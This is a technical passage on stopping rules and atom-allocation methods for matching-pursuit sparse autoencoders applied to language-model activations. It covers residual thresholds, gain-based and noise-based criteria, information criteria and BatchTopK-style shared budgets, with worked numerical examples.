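The same input gives the same activation each time, apart from tiny rounding errors, so an activation has no measurement noise like a camera's. "Noise" can only mean the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't represent with a few atoms, and nobody knows the size of that part in advance.

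The noise level is also hard to estimate. With fewer atoms than dimensions, one could fit all of them by least squares and estimate the noise from the residual. Kallummil and Kalyani (2017), in *Signal and Noise Statistics Oblivious Sparse Reconstruction using OMP/OLS*, point out that this fails when atoms outnumber dimensions, because a full fit then normally leaves no residual.

The leftover in real activations also does not behave like Gaussian noise of fixed strength. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction errors of SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations to predict the size of the error from the activation, and tested them on another 97,000. The regressions predicted 70% to 95% of the variation, and larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens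 as smaller ones. The length of Gaussian noise in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would vary by only about 1.5% from token to token, with no pattern. If the leftover is consistently larger on some tokens, a single threshold will be too strict for those and too loose for others.

Engels and colleagues could also predict about half of the error vector itself from the activation. They suggest that this part includes features the SAE hasn't learned. The remaining, nonlinear part is the closest thing to a noise floor because, in the middle layers, its size stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows at a fixed L0. Replacing the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit reduced it only slightly. But leaving it out raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so it isn't noise in its effect on the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists several possible sources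 for the leftover, including a dense component that no sparse dictionary would fit, and treats the question as unresolved.

The residual also depends on the dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with Gemma Scope, a public set of general-purpose SAEs. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs left smaller residuals with less linear structure. So some of the "noise" a general dictionary leaves consists of features that another dictionary has atoms for.

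Suppose the dictionary has no atoms for the two smallest components of activation A. After the pursuit selects the three correct atoms, the residual still has an energy of 2, which no atom in the dictionary properly represents. A threshold of 10 stops the pursuit after two atoms and misses the third. A threshold of 1 makes it continue with unrelated atoms, and at the chance overlap of 0.15 assumed earlier, it needs about 31 of them to reduce the energy from 2 to 1. Any threshold from 2 up to just under 6 gives the right three atoms, but choosing one requires knowing how much energy the missing features have.

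For activations, then, a residual threshold is a choice about how much detail to keep. The noise formula cannot make that choice.

### Chanin's test on Gemma 2 2B

Chanin's experiment with MP-SAEs compares a residual threshold with a fixed count on a real language model. Chanin trained three MP-SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 32,000 atoms and 300 million tokens of text:

| MP-SAE | Error threshold | Step cap | Mean L0 |
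|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, sparser | 50 | 300 | about 85 |
| Threshold, denser | 30 | 400 | about 265 |
| Fixed count | 0 | 85 | 85 |

Lowering the threshold by 40% roughly tripled L0. Neither threshold looks like it came from a measured noise level. If they apply to the residual's length, the Gaussian formula gives σ values of about 0.99 and 0.59, and the same activations can't have two different noise levels.

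Training with a threshold took about a day on one H100. A batch takes as long as its slowest token, so training time depends much more on the maximum number of steps than on the mean L0. The sparser MP-SAE used only about 85 atoms per token on average but took nearly as long to train as if every token had used 300. The fixed-count version trained more than three times as fast, which is consistent with its limit of 85 steps, since 300 is about 3.5 times that.

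Chanin compared these MP-SAEs with two other types of SAE at the same L0. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest encoder outputs across a whole batch, and Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller groups of atoms within the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. The MP-SAEs explained more variance than either type. The fixed-count version reconstructed activations slightly better than the thresholded one, so letting the count vary did not improve reconstruction here. One reason may be that equal error on every token does not minimise average error, as a later chapter explains.

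The MP-SAEs did worse on the two tests of whether their atoms were useful:

- **Sparse probing.** This test trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from only a few atoms. On more than 140 datasets, the MP-SAEs scored clearly worse than the other SAEs, with either one atom or 16.
- **Feature absorption.** Absorption happens when an atom for something specific takes over part of a general feature, so the general atom fails to activate where it should. The MP-SAEs had much more of it than the ordinary SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the least.

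Absorption can lower the error at a given L0, because one atom represents what would otherwise take two. Chanin suggests this may be how MP-SAEs reconstruct so well. The fixed-count version had the same weaknesses, at least in probing, so the threshold probably didn't cause them.

Chanin recommends the fixed count when training an MP-SAE, but recommends other SAEs as a first choice for interpretability work. The evidence comes from only one layer of one model, with a fixed-count run at a single L0, and Chanin says the analysis is not rigorous. It is a good reason to try a fixed count first when training, but it doesn't test thresholds on an existing dictionary.

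### Step caps and repeated atoms

The thresholded runs could end because the error fell below the threshold, because the pursuit selected an atom it had already used, or because it reached the cap. The reconstruction met the target only in the first case, and the mean L0 does not show how often each case occurred. With a mean of 85 and a cap of 300, at most 28% of tokens can have used 300 atoms. With a mean of 265 and a cap of 400, up to 66% could have used 400, and the threshold would then have had little effect on most tokens.

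Stopping at a repeated atom makes the error harder to interpret. In the two-atom example from the first chapter, this rule ends MP with a residual energy of 0.230, even if the threshold is 0.1 and one more step would have reached it. Atoms with norm below one, like those in Chanin's sparser MP-SAEs, make the problem worse because the pursuit may stop almost immediately. The rule has no effect on OMP.

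The atoms should have length one and the repeated-atom option should be off so that the residual threshold works as stated. A cap on the number of steps is still necessary to limit the running time, but the user should count how often it stops the pursuit before the residual reaches the threshold.

### Calibrating a threshold to a target L0

Since the noise level is unknown, a practical approach is to choose a mean L0 and find the threshold that produces it. For a fixed dictionary, this takes only one long run:

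1. Take several thousand tokens from the same layer and kind of text as the final analysis. Apply the same centring and scaling, and set aside tokens with massive activations.
2. Run the pursuit on each token up to the cap, with no threshold. After every step, save the residual energy and the number of distinct atoms. For a relative threshold, divide each residual energy by the token's starting energy.
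3. Pick a trial threshold. For each token, find the first step at which the saved value is at or below it, and read off the number of atoms. If there is no such step, use the number at the cap and mark the token as capped.
4. Average the counts. If the mean L0 is too high, raise the threshold, and if it is too low, lower it. Repeat until the mean matches the target.
5. Check the mean L0 and the share of capped tokens on a fresh sample.

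Residual energy never rises during a pursuit, so lowering the threshold never makes the pursuit stop sooner, which is why the search in step 4 works. The Overcomplete library has no threshold, but the Kempner Institute documents that its encoder returns the final residual along with the coefficients. Users can run the encoder with several fixed numbers of iterations and calculate the error from each residual.

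Token position matters too. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so a threshold calibrated on short texts would probably give a higher L0 on long ones.

In the example activations, a cap can hide the effect of a threshold. With an absolute threshold of 10 and no cap, A, B and C get 2, 5 and 5 atoms, a mean of 4. With a cap of four steps, they get 2, 4 and 4, a mean of 3.33. The 90% rule without a cap has the same mean, but its counts are 2, 6 and 2, so comparing only the means would miss the difference between these two rules.

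If more than a percent or two of tokens reach the cap, it is worth raising the cap and recalibrating. If that takes too long, the results should include the share of capped tokens and their average error, because the counts for those tokens are only lower bounds on what the threshold would have required. When most tokens are capped, the rule is effectively a fixed count, and it is simpler to set a fixed count directly.

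A residual threshold calibrated on one model does not carry over to others. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports the residuals of SAEs with 8,192 atoms on a dataset of captioned images. The residual was 0.19 with 32 active atoms for BGE-base, a small text model, but still 0.32 with 128 active atoms for the image model DINOv2-large. A threshold of 0.2 would suit BGE-base, but the residual for DINOv2-large stayed above it at every sparsity level tested.

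The threshold also needs recalibrating after the dictionary is retrained, because the atoms adapt to the stopping rule. During training, the user can recalibrate it every few thousand batches.

Reading the capped tokens can help explain why they reached the cap. If most of them have activations with unusually large norms, a relative threshold may work better. If their norms are ordinary but they come from one kind of text, such as code or a foreign language, the dictionary probably lacks atoms for that text, and lowering the threshold would only add unrelated atoms.

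## Stopping when the next atom adds too little

A gain rule stops the pursuit when even the best remaining atom would explain very little of the activation, however large the residual is. A residual threshold, by contrast, makes the pursuit add unrelated atoms when part of the activation matches no atom.

The test takes almost no extra compute, because the pursuit finds the largest inner product c anyway, and the gain is c² with MP and at least c² with OMP. There are four common versions, which stop the pursuit when:

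- the next coefficient is too small: |c| < θ
- the gain is too small a share of the activation's original energy: c² < g‖x‖²
- noise alone could explain the inner product: |c| ≤ σ√(2 log p)
- the atom correlates too weakly with the current residual: |c| ≤ τ‖r‖

Here p is the number of atoms, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and log is the natural logarithm. One of the standard stopping conditions Lu lists for OMP is that no atom correlates significantly with the residual.

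The first two rules give these counts on the example activations:

| Activation | Gain from each atom | Atoms with a coefficient of at least 2.5 | Atoms with a gain of at least 5% of the original energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64, 16, 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 16, 16, 16, 9, 9, 9 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6,400, 1,600, 400, 100, 100 | 5 | 2 |

As with residual thresholds, the absolute rule treats A and C differently, while the relative rule treats them the same. Centring also affects the relative rule. With the common component of energy 900 from the previous chapter included, 5% of the original energy is about 49, so A would keep only its largest atom and B would keep none. Centring does not affect a minimum coefficient, which can also set a shared budget for many tokens, as the next chapter explains.

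Chanin's list of stopping conditions for the MP-SAE code in SAELens does not include a gain rule. But a user can apply any gain rule to one long run after it finishes, because each step's gain is the difference between two successive residual energies.

### Gains can rise again

Residual energy never rises during a pursuit, but the gain per step can. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), and let x = 2.6d₁ + 2.5d₂ = (1.1, 2). The two atoms partly cancel, so their inner products with x are only 1.1 and 0.94. MP picks d₁ first, with c = 1.1, which leaves a residual of (0, 2). The residual's inner product with d₂ is 1.6, so the gain rises from 1.21 in the first step to 2.56 in the second. With a minimum coefficient of 1.5, the pursuit would stop before picking any atom, although both true coefficients are at least 2.5.

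It is therefore safer to run the pursuit up to a cap and keep every atom up to the last step that passes the test than to stop at the first failure, but every token then takes as much compute as the cap allows.

A minimum coefficient causes another problem in MP, because some steps only correct earlier ones and the rule can stop the pursuit before those corrections. In the first chapter's two-atom example, the steps had coefficients of 2.6, 0.64 and −0.384. A minimum of 0.5 stops the pursuit after two steps, when it has chosen the right atoms but given them coefficients of 2.6 and 0.64 instead of 2 and 1. Refitting the chosen atoms by least squares at the end corrects the coefficients.

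### The bound from a known noise level

In 768 dimensions, Gaussian noise has length about 27.7σ, but it is spread across all directions, so its inner product with any single atom is typically about σ. The largest of p such inner products is about σ√(2 log p), which is 4.4σ for 16,384 atoms. So an inner product well above 4.4σ probably comes from something other than noise.

Cai and Wang add a safety margin η and stop OMP when the largest inner product is at most σ√(2(1 + η) log p). They prove that this finds exactly the K true atoms with probability at least

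1 − K / (p^η √(2 log p))

if the coherence μ is below 1/(2K − 1), as for the residual threshold, and every true coefficient is at least

2σ√(2(1 + η) log p) / (1 − (2K − 1)μ)

in absolute value. This minimum is much lower than before. If the atoms hardly overlap and η is zero, each coefficient must be at least 8.8σ, compared with about 60σ for the residual threshold. At a coherence of 0.15 and with three atoms, both requirements are four times as high.

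The safety margin η is worth including. For three atoms, the guaranteed probability of success is only 32% with η = 0. Setting η = 0.5 raises it to 99.5% and raises the stopping threshold from 4.4σ to 5.4σ.

### How much a random atom explains

The previous chapter showed that activations have no known σ. Comparing the next atom with the residual itself removes σ from the rule, but the user still needs to know how well an atom would match pure noise by chance. If the atoms point in random directions, the estimate takes three steps:

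1. Take the inner product of an atom with the noise vector, divide it by the vector's length and multiply it by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The result is roughly a standard normal variable.
2. The largest square among p such variables is up to about 2 log p.
3. Dividing by d gives the share of the noise's energy that the best atom explains, which is up to about 2 log(p)/d.

For 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this is 20.8/2,304, or 0.9%. A random atom would explain 0.04% on average, so choosing the best of 32,768 makes the gain about 20 times larger. The formula slightly overestimates the gain, and the median for the best atom is nearer 0.8%.

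This estimate assumes random atoms, and the atoms in trained dictionaries are not random. For a dictionary the size of the one in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, whose directions start out random, the same median calculation gives 2.2% of the energy, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.148. This agrees with the benchmark's average overlap of about 0.15 between closest neighbours.

A gain near the chance level is not evidence that the activation contains the atom's feature, because a vector unrelated to the dictionary would give a similar gain. These gains add up. If each step removed 0.8% of the remaining energy, 85 steps would explain about half the energy of a pure noise vector. Later steps would remove somewhat less, because the pursuit uses the best-matching atoms first, but the reconstruction would still seem to improve steadily.

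### Stopping at the chance level

Stopping when |c| ≤ τ‖r‖ means adding the next atom only if it explains more than a fraction τ² of the remaining energy. Setting τ² slightly above 2 log(p)/d stops the pursuit when the best atom does no better than chance.

Fletcher and Rangan (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit: A Brownian Motion Analysis*, prove that such a threshold works for large random dictionaries. If K atoms of equal size remain and hardly overlap, the best one explains about 1/K of the residual. A wrong atom explains at most about 2 log(p)/d. A threshold can separate the two when

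d > 2K log p.

With 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, that allows K up to about 110, far more than the coherence guarantee does. But the theorem holds in the limit of very large problems and requires the signal's energy to grow without bound relative to the noise. In simulations with 100 atoms and the best threshold for each setting, OMP found the wrong support in 3% to 5% of runs without noise, and in 15% to 20% of runs where the signal had 100 times the energy of the noise.

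The same inequality shows how the rule can fail on activations with many atoms. If an activation consists of 200 atoms of equal size, each explains about 0.5% of it. That is below the chance level of 0.9%, so the pursuit may stop before it picks any atom. The synthetic benchmark averages 34 active features of fairly similar size, which is close to the limit of about 39 equal-sized atoms for its 768 dimensions.

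Joseph (2011), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensions with Random Designs and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, gives a version for finite problems. For atoms of length one, the threshold is

τ² = 2(1 + a) log(p)/d,

where a is a safety margin. The main term in the bound on the probability of failure is 2(K + 1)/p^a. With 32 true atoms and 32,768 in the dictionary, a = 0.5 gives 36% and a = 1 gives 0.2%. The second choice requires each atom to explain 1.8% of the residual, twice the chance level. When the conditions hold, OMP picks no wrong atoms, and the average squared size of the coefficients it misses is below a limit that depends on the number of dimensions. Joseph also proves a result for vectors with a few large coefficients and many small ones, which is probably a better description of activations than exact sparsity.

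Another way to set the threshold is to choose the probability of a false atom directly. In *Blind Denoising with Random Greedy Pursuits*, Moussallam, Gramfort and colleagues (2013) treat the inner products between noise and the atoms as independent and derive the distribution of the largest. They stop when the best correlation is no longer larger than noise alone would be likely to produce. For 32,768 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this gives a threshold of about 1.1% of the residual energy for a 1% chance of a false atom, and about 1.9% for a one-in-a-million chance. Making a false atom 10,000 times less likely therefore less than doubles the threshold, which fits their observation that the results are not very sensitive to this setting.

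When Moussallam and colleagues ran their method on pure white noise, it selected no atoms. On simulated recordings of the brain's magnetic field, it beat competing methods that used the true noise level. But the method also averages many randomised pursuits, so that improvement can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone.

### Residual ratio thresholding

Residual ratio thresholding, from Kallummil and Kalyani (2018), in *Signal and Noise Statistics Oblivious Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, tests how much the residual shrinks at each step and needs neither σ nor K. It works as follows:

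1. Run OMP for k_max steps. Kallummil and Kalyani use about half the number of dimensions.
2. At each step k, divide the new residual's length by the old one: RR(k) = ‖r_k‖/‖r_{k−1}‖. The share of energy that the step removes is 1 − RR(k)².
3. Calculate a threshold for each step, Γ(k) = √F⁻¹(α / (k_max(p − k + 1))). Here α is the accepted probability of a false atom, such as 0.01, and F⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters (d − k)/2 and 1/2.
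4. Find the last step at which RR(k) ≤ Γ(k), and keep the atoms chosen up to that step. If no step passes, raise α until one does.

If the residual is pure Gaussian noise and the next atom is fixed in advance, the squared ratio of the two lengths follows this Beta distribution exactly. But OMP chooses the best of p − k + 1 candidates, and the method tests k_max steps. Dividing α by both numbers allows for the extra chances of finding a good match by luck.

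With 2,304 dimensions, 32,768 atoms and α = 0.01, an early step must remove about 1.7% of the remaining energy, nearly twice the chance level. This threshold rises slowly as the pursuit uses up dimensions.

Kallummil and Kalyani prove that the method finds the exact support with probability at least 1 − 1/d − α under two conditions. The noise must be low relative to the smallest coefficient, and the dictionary must satisfy the restricted isometry property from the previous chapter, with a constant below 1/√(K + 1) for combinations of K + 1 atoms. A dictionary with a coherence of 0.15 can't meet the second condition if K is more than 43. In their comparison, OMP with a known K or σ has the same isometry condition. By their formula, not knowing K or σ lowers the tolerable noise by less than 1% at the threshold above.

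They tested the method on random dictionaries with 200 dimensions and 300 or 900 atoms, and on a structured one with 128 dimensions and 256 atoms. Each signal combined six atoms of equal size and had three times the energy of the noise. In four experiments of 100 runs each, the method selected no false atoms. It differed from OMP given the true number of atoms in only one run, when it missed an atom. Cross-validation, which chooses the number of atoms by predicting held-out data, selected more false atoms. OMP with Cai and Wang's threshold on residual length often missed true atoms, even though it used the correct σ.

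The earlier *Tuning Free Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Kallummil and Kalyani, 2017) needs no probability setting. It also runs OMP for many steps, but chooses the step with the smallest ratio, where the residual shrinks by the largest fraction. The idea is that this happens when the last true atom is added, because only noise remains afterward.

This doesn't work well when the coefficients differ greatly in size. Suppose A and B each have an additional leftover with an energy of 1, spread so thinly that no atom explains much of it:

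| Step | A: energy left | A: ratio to previous energy | B: energy left | B: ratio to previous energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 | – | 76 | – |
| 1 | 23 | 0.26 | 60 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.30 | 44 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.43 | 28 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 19 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 6 | about 1 | about 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |

The sharpest drop gives six atoms for B, which is correct, but only one for A. Kallummil and Kalyani warn of this weakness. Their illustration of the method uses three coefficients of equal size, whereas Vompa found steeply decaying coefficients in a language model.

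Residual ratio thresholding gives the right counts, five and six, because it uses the last step that passes. But its count also depends on the leftover. If A's leftover had an energy of 100 instead of 1, A's two smallest atoms would each explain only about 1% of the residual, and the method would count only three.

### Information criteria and description length

An information criterion scores every step of the pursuit and picks the one with the lowest score. The score adds a measure of error to a penalty on the number of atoms. For Gaussian noise of unknown strength, it is

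d log(‖r_k‖²/d) + penalty for k atoms.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed to give good predictions and adds a penalty of 2 per atom, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is designed to find the true model and adds log d per atom. Both are also gain rules, because adding an atom lowers the score when the atom explains more than a fraction 1 − exp(−penalty/d) of the remaining energy, or roughly the penalty divided by d.

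The standard penalties assume that the user considers atoms in a fixed order. A pursuit searches the whole dictionary for the best one, which calls for an additional penalty. The extended BIC adds twice the logarithm of the number of possible supports of size k. For 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the requirements are:

| Criterion | Penalty for the atom | Share of remaining energy it must explain |
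|---|---|---|
| AIC, any atom | 2 | 0.09% |
| BIC, any atom | 7.7 | 0.34% |
| Extended BIC, first atom | 28.5 | 1.2% |
| Extended BIC, 32nd atom | 21.6 | 0.93% |
| Extended BIC, 85th atom | 19.6 | 0.85% |

AIC and ordinary BIC don't work here because the best random atom explains about 0.8%, which easily passes both. On pure noise they would probably add hundreds of atoms. The extended BIC's threshold starts above the chance level, but its penalty for each new atom falls as the support grows, because the number of possible supports grows more slowly with each atom. By the 85th atom, the threshold is barely above the chance level.

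Minimizing description length, the number of bits needed to encode the activation, leads to nearly the same rule. Each atom needs 15 bits to identify it among 32,768, and its coefficient needs about ½ log₂ d bits at the usual precision, or 5.6. Adding the atom shrinks the residual, which then needs fewer bits. Removing 1% of the residual's energy saves (d/2) log₂(1/0.99), or 16.7 bits. An atom that takes 20.6 bits must therefore remove about 1.2% of the energy to shorten the encoding, the same as the extended BIC requires for the first atom.

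If σ is known, the first term of the score becomes ‖r_k‖²/σ², and the rule sets a minimum coefficient. With a penalty of 28.5, an MP step must have a coefficient above 5.3σ.

The version for unknown noise needs a step cap well below d. Without one, OMP would eventually reach zero error, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the score would always be lowest at the end of the pursuit.

### How well the assumptions fit activations

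No published work seems to test noise-based correlation bounds, chance-level thresholds or residual ratio thresholding on neural activations. Information criteria and description length would also need testing on activations before anyone relied on the atom counts they give. All these methods share three doubtful assumptions.

The first assumption is that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, but Engels and colleagues found structure in the errors of SAEs. If the leftover mostly lies in a few directions, and the atoms do too, the best atom will match it by chance much better than the formula predicts. With 300 effective dimensions instead of 2,304, the best of 32,768 atoms would explain about 7% of the leftover by chance. Thresholds of 1% or 2% would then accept many meaningless atoms. The information criteria have the same problem, because they count all d coordinates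 as independent observations.

The second assumption is that the dictionary contains every feature. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 10 but no atom of its own, and the closest atom has an inner product of 0.3 with its direction. That atom gets a coefficient of 3, which passes a minimum of 2.5. If the residual has an energy of 300, the atom explains 3% of it, more than three times the chance level. A gain above chance shows that the atom is related to something in the residual, but the network may not be using the feature that the atom represents.

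The third assumption is low coherence. A large dictionary can lose its guarantee because of a single pair of near-duplicate atoms. Costa and colleagues argue from experiments with handwritten digits that ordinary SAEs favour nearly orthogonal atoms, so the assumption may be more reasonable for ordinary SAEs than for MP-SAEs. MP-SAEs can also improve their reconstruction by fitting the overlap between atoms, which a later chapter covers.

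A better threshold would come from the dictionary and the activations themselves. This is an old idea in signal processing. Davis and colleagues found that the residuals of a long pursuit settle into a "generic noise with respect to the dictionary", and used this to separate a signal's structure from its noise. For activations, a user could estimate a chance level as follows:

1. Run the pursuit for a moderate number of steps on tens of thousands of tokens, and calculate the covariance of the residuals.
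2. Generate random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance. They vary most in the same directions as the residuals but contain no sparse features.
3. For each random vector, record the share of energy that the best atom explains.
4. Set τ² to the 99th percentile of these shares.

This corrects for uneven noise but not for missing features. It may also be too strict, since the covariance includes any features the pursuit hasn't yet removed.

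The synthetic benchmark would be a good place to test the rule because the active features are known for every sample. A test with the true dictionary of 16,384 directions would show whether the rule stops near the correct number of atoms. The benchmark's recommended SAEs have only 4,096 atoms, so repeating the test with one of their dictionaries would show how many false atoms the rule allows when most features have no atom.

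## Dividing a total number of atoms among tokens

The aim of a shared budget is the lowest total error over a group of tokens for a fixed total number of atoms. Let E_t(n) be the residual energy of token t after n atoms. With N atoms for all the tokens together, the task is to choose the counts n_t that

minimise Σ E_t(n_t) subject to Σ n_t = N.

The gain from an atom is the drop in its token's residual energy when the atom is added. Suppose each token's gains shrink from one atom to the next. If the last atom given to one token had a gain of 4, and the next atom for another token would have a gain of 9, then removing the first and adding the second would lower the total error by 5 without changing the total number of atoms, N. No such swap can lower the error in the best division, so there is a level λ, the same for all tokens, such that every atom in use has a gain of at least λ and every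 unused atom has a gain of at most λ.

Sorting the gains of all tokens together and keeping the N largest gives this division. In MP, λ is equivalent to a minimum coefficient of √λ, and the budget only determines the size of that minimum.

Suppose we divide eight atoms between activations A and B. The eight largest gains are 64 and 16 from A, and 16, 16, 16, 9, 9 and 9 from B, so A gets two atoms and B gets six. This leaves a total energy of 6, whereas four atoms each would leave 19 (1 from A and 18 from B).

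If token C is added and the budget rises to twelve atoms, C gets five, because even its smallest gain, 100, is larger than any gain in A or B. A gets two and B gets five, which leaves a total error of 15, compared with 119 if each token got four. B's last three gains are all 9 and the budget covers only two of them, so no single λ gives exactly twelve atoms. Such ties hardly matter with thousands of tokens.

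C gets so many atoms only because the total error measures energy in absolute units. Minimizing the average share of unexplained energy instead requires dividing each gain by its token's starting energy. A and C then have identical gains, so A gets 3 of the twelve atoms, B gets 6 and C gets 3. The choice matters most for tokens with massive activations, which can take a large part of the budget when error is measured in absolute units.

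### Why a residual threshold divides atoms differently

A per-token residual threshold limits the worst error, not the average error. It sometimes agrees with the equal-gain rule, as when a threshold of 8 also gives A two atoms and B six. But a threshold of 25 gives A one atom and B four, leaving a total error of 22 + 18 = 40. With the same five atoms, the equal-gain rule would give A two and B three, leaving a total error of 33.

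The difference is larger when part of an activation matches no atom. Suppose A also has a leftover with an energy of 20, and each further atom removes 2.25% of what remains, the chance level for an overlap of 0.15. With A and B as the only tokens, the rules give:

| Rule | Atoms for A | Atoms for B | Total energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual energy of at most 10 | 36 | 5 | 18.9 |
| Fixed count of 20 steps | 20 | 6 | 14.2 |
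| Equal gain, 41 atoms in all | 35 | 6 | 10.1 |

The threshold assigns 31 atoms to A's leftover, the last of which reduces the error by only 0.23, while B lacks an atom that would reduce it by 9. Even the fixed count leaves less error than the threshold, with fewer atoms. This may be why Chanin's MP-SAE with a fixed count reconstructed slightly better than the one with a threshold, although the two SAEs also had different dictionaries.

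### When gains do not shrink

The argument for equal gains assumes that a token's gains never grow from one step to the next. This is guaranteed when the atoms are orthonormal, but it can fail when they overlap. In the previous chapter's example, x = (1.1, 2), MP's gains were 1.21 and then 2.56. Suppose we have two atoms to divide between this token and another whose gains are 1.5 and 1.5. A rule that always takes the largest available gain gives both atoms to the other token, for a total gain of 3.0. Giving both to x would yield 3.77, but the rule never reaches the gain of 2.56 because x's first gain is less than 1.5.

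A small change fixes this. For a given λ, each token takes the count n that minimises

E_t(n) + λn.

Here λ is a penalty for each atom. With λ = 1.6, the token x has a total of 5.21 with no atoms, 5.6 with one and 4.64 with two. Two atoms give the lowest total, so x gets two, and the other token gets none.

The resulting division has the lowest total error possible for the number of atoms it uses, even if the gains from successive atoms rise and fall. If another division with the same number of atoms had less error, its sum of E_t(n_t) + λn_t over all tokens would also be lower. That is impossible, because each token's n_t already minimizes its own term in the sum. The method may be unable to produce some totals, but this is a minor problem when there are many tokens.

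A higher λ lowers the mean L0. For a fixed dictionary, the user can find the λ that gives a target mean L0 from one long run, as when calibrating a residual threshold. For each token and each number of atoms, the calculation should use the lowest residual energy reached, because MP can pick an atom again and lower the error without adding to the number of atoms used.

The same λ then applies to new tokens, so a token's atom count doesn't depend on which other tokens are in the sample. Pursuit must still run up to the cap for each new token.

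E_t(n) is the error with the first n atoms the pursuit selected, and a different set of n atoms might give a lower error. The division also minimises only reconstruction error, so it can still include atoms that reduce error by chance.

### BatchTopK

The papers in the rest of this chapter test their rules in ordinary SAEs, which score all the atoms in one pass, rather than in a pursuit.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, came closest to the equal-gain rule. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, so during training the number of atoms a token gets depends on the other tokens in its batch. After training, they apply the same threshold to every token, which is the smallest output kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. One of their SAEs used a single atom on some tokens and more than 80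 on others.

In SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B with an average of 16, 32 or 64 atoms per token, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK at equal k. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but on Gemma it degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at k = 16.

BatchTopK's advantage over TopK is modest. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, trained both on three layers of GPT-2 Small. For k from 32 to 256, BatchTopK's error was 2% to 10% lower. At k = 512, it was slightly higher in one of the three layers.

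The fixed threshold can also give a different average number of atoms than intended. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP activations from one set of images and tested them on another. With k set to 140, BatchTopK used about 153 atoms per image and explained 94.3% of the test set's variance, while TopK used 140 and explained 93.3%. Interpolating between TopK's results at 140 and 180 atoms suggests it would explain about 94.0% with 153, so most of BatchTopK's lead came from using more atoms. The threshold needs calibrating on the same kind of data as the final analysis, and a fair comparison uses the measured L0 rather than the nominal k.

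In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) make the connection to the allocation problem explicit by writing BatchTopK as a constraint on the mean number of atoms, with one Lagrange multiplier for all tokens that plays the role of λ. They object that BatchTopK, like other SAEs, assumes the same distribution of counts at every position in a text. In two language models, they found that the activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, rises steadily with position. This is a strong objection to a fixed k but a weaker one to a shared λ, which gives later tokens more atoms if they have more large gains.

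Stępień and colleagues object instead that the variation in BatchTopK's counts is "largely incidental", because several high outputs may be redundant. Scoring every atom in one pass does have this weakness, since two nearly identical atoms can both have large outputs even though the second adds almost nothing. A pursuit subtracts the first atom before it scores the second, so the second atom's gain is small.

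If used in a pursuit, BatchTopK would become the equal-gain rule, with λ chosen to meet a target mean L0. Leask and Nanda had already worked on BatchTopK when they developed ITDA, but they gave it a fixed number of steps. BatchTopK is still used for ordinary SAEs, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for all its SAEs.

### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, considers how to allocate a batch's budget of M matches between tokens and atoms to minimise reconstruction error. Ayonrinde assumes that the largest encoder outputs reduce the error most, which he calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. This is reasonable when atoms have length one and rarely cancel each other, but Ayonrinde notes that some small outputs may still be important in context. A pursuit does not need the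 assumption to minimise reconstruction error, since it can directly measure how much each atom reduces it.

Mutual Choice keeps the M largest outputs wherever they occur, which makes it nearly the same as BatchTopK. Feature Choice limits the number of tokens for each atom instead. The atom ranked i by frequency gets its m_i highest-scoring tokens, where

m_i is proportional to 1/(i + β).

The number of tokens given to each atom follows a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies do. Ayonrinde measured a β of about 6.8 for activations the size of GPT-2 Small's. Giving every atom the same number of tokens instead lowered the loss recovered by more than 10%.

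Ayonrinde trained SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, first with Mutual Choice and then, for some of them, with Feature Choice. Both methods gave higher loss recovered than TopK at equal sparsity. The Feature Choice SAEs had no dead atoms (atoms that almost never activate). Ayonrinde compares this with 7% for a TopK SAE with 16 million atoms and 64.7% for another SAE with 34 million. But those figures come from other groups' SAEs, and the absence of dead atoms is expected because Feature Choice makes every atom active in every batch.

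The number of atoms used for a token depends on the dictionary. For example, the token that marks the beginning of a text has the same activation every time, so a single atom could represent it, but Ayonrinde's SAE used ten. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAE, these tokens formed a separate peak at the low end of the distribution of atoms per token. A low count for this token means that the dictionary has a suitable atom for a very common activation.

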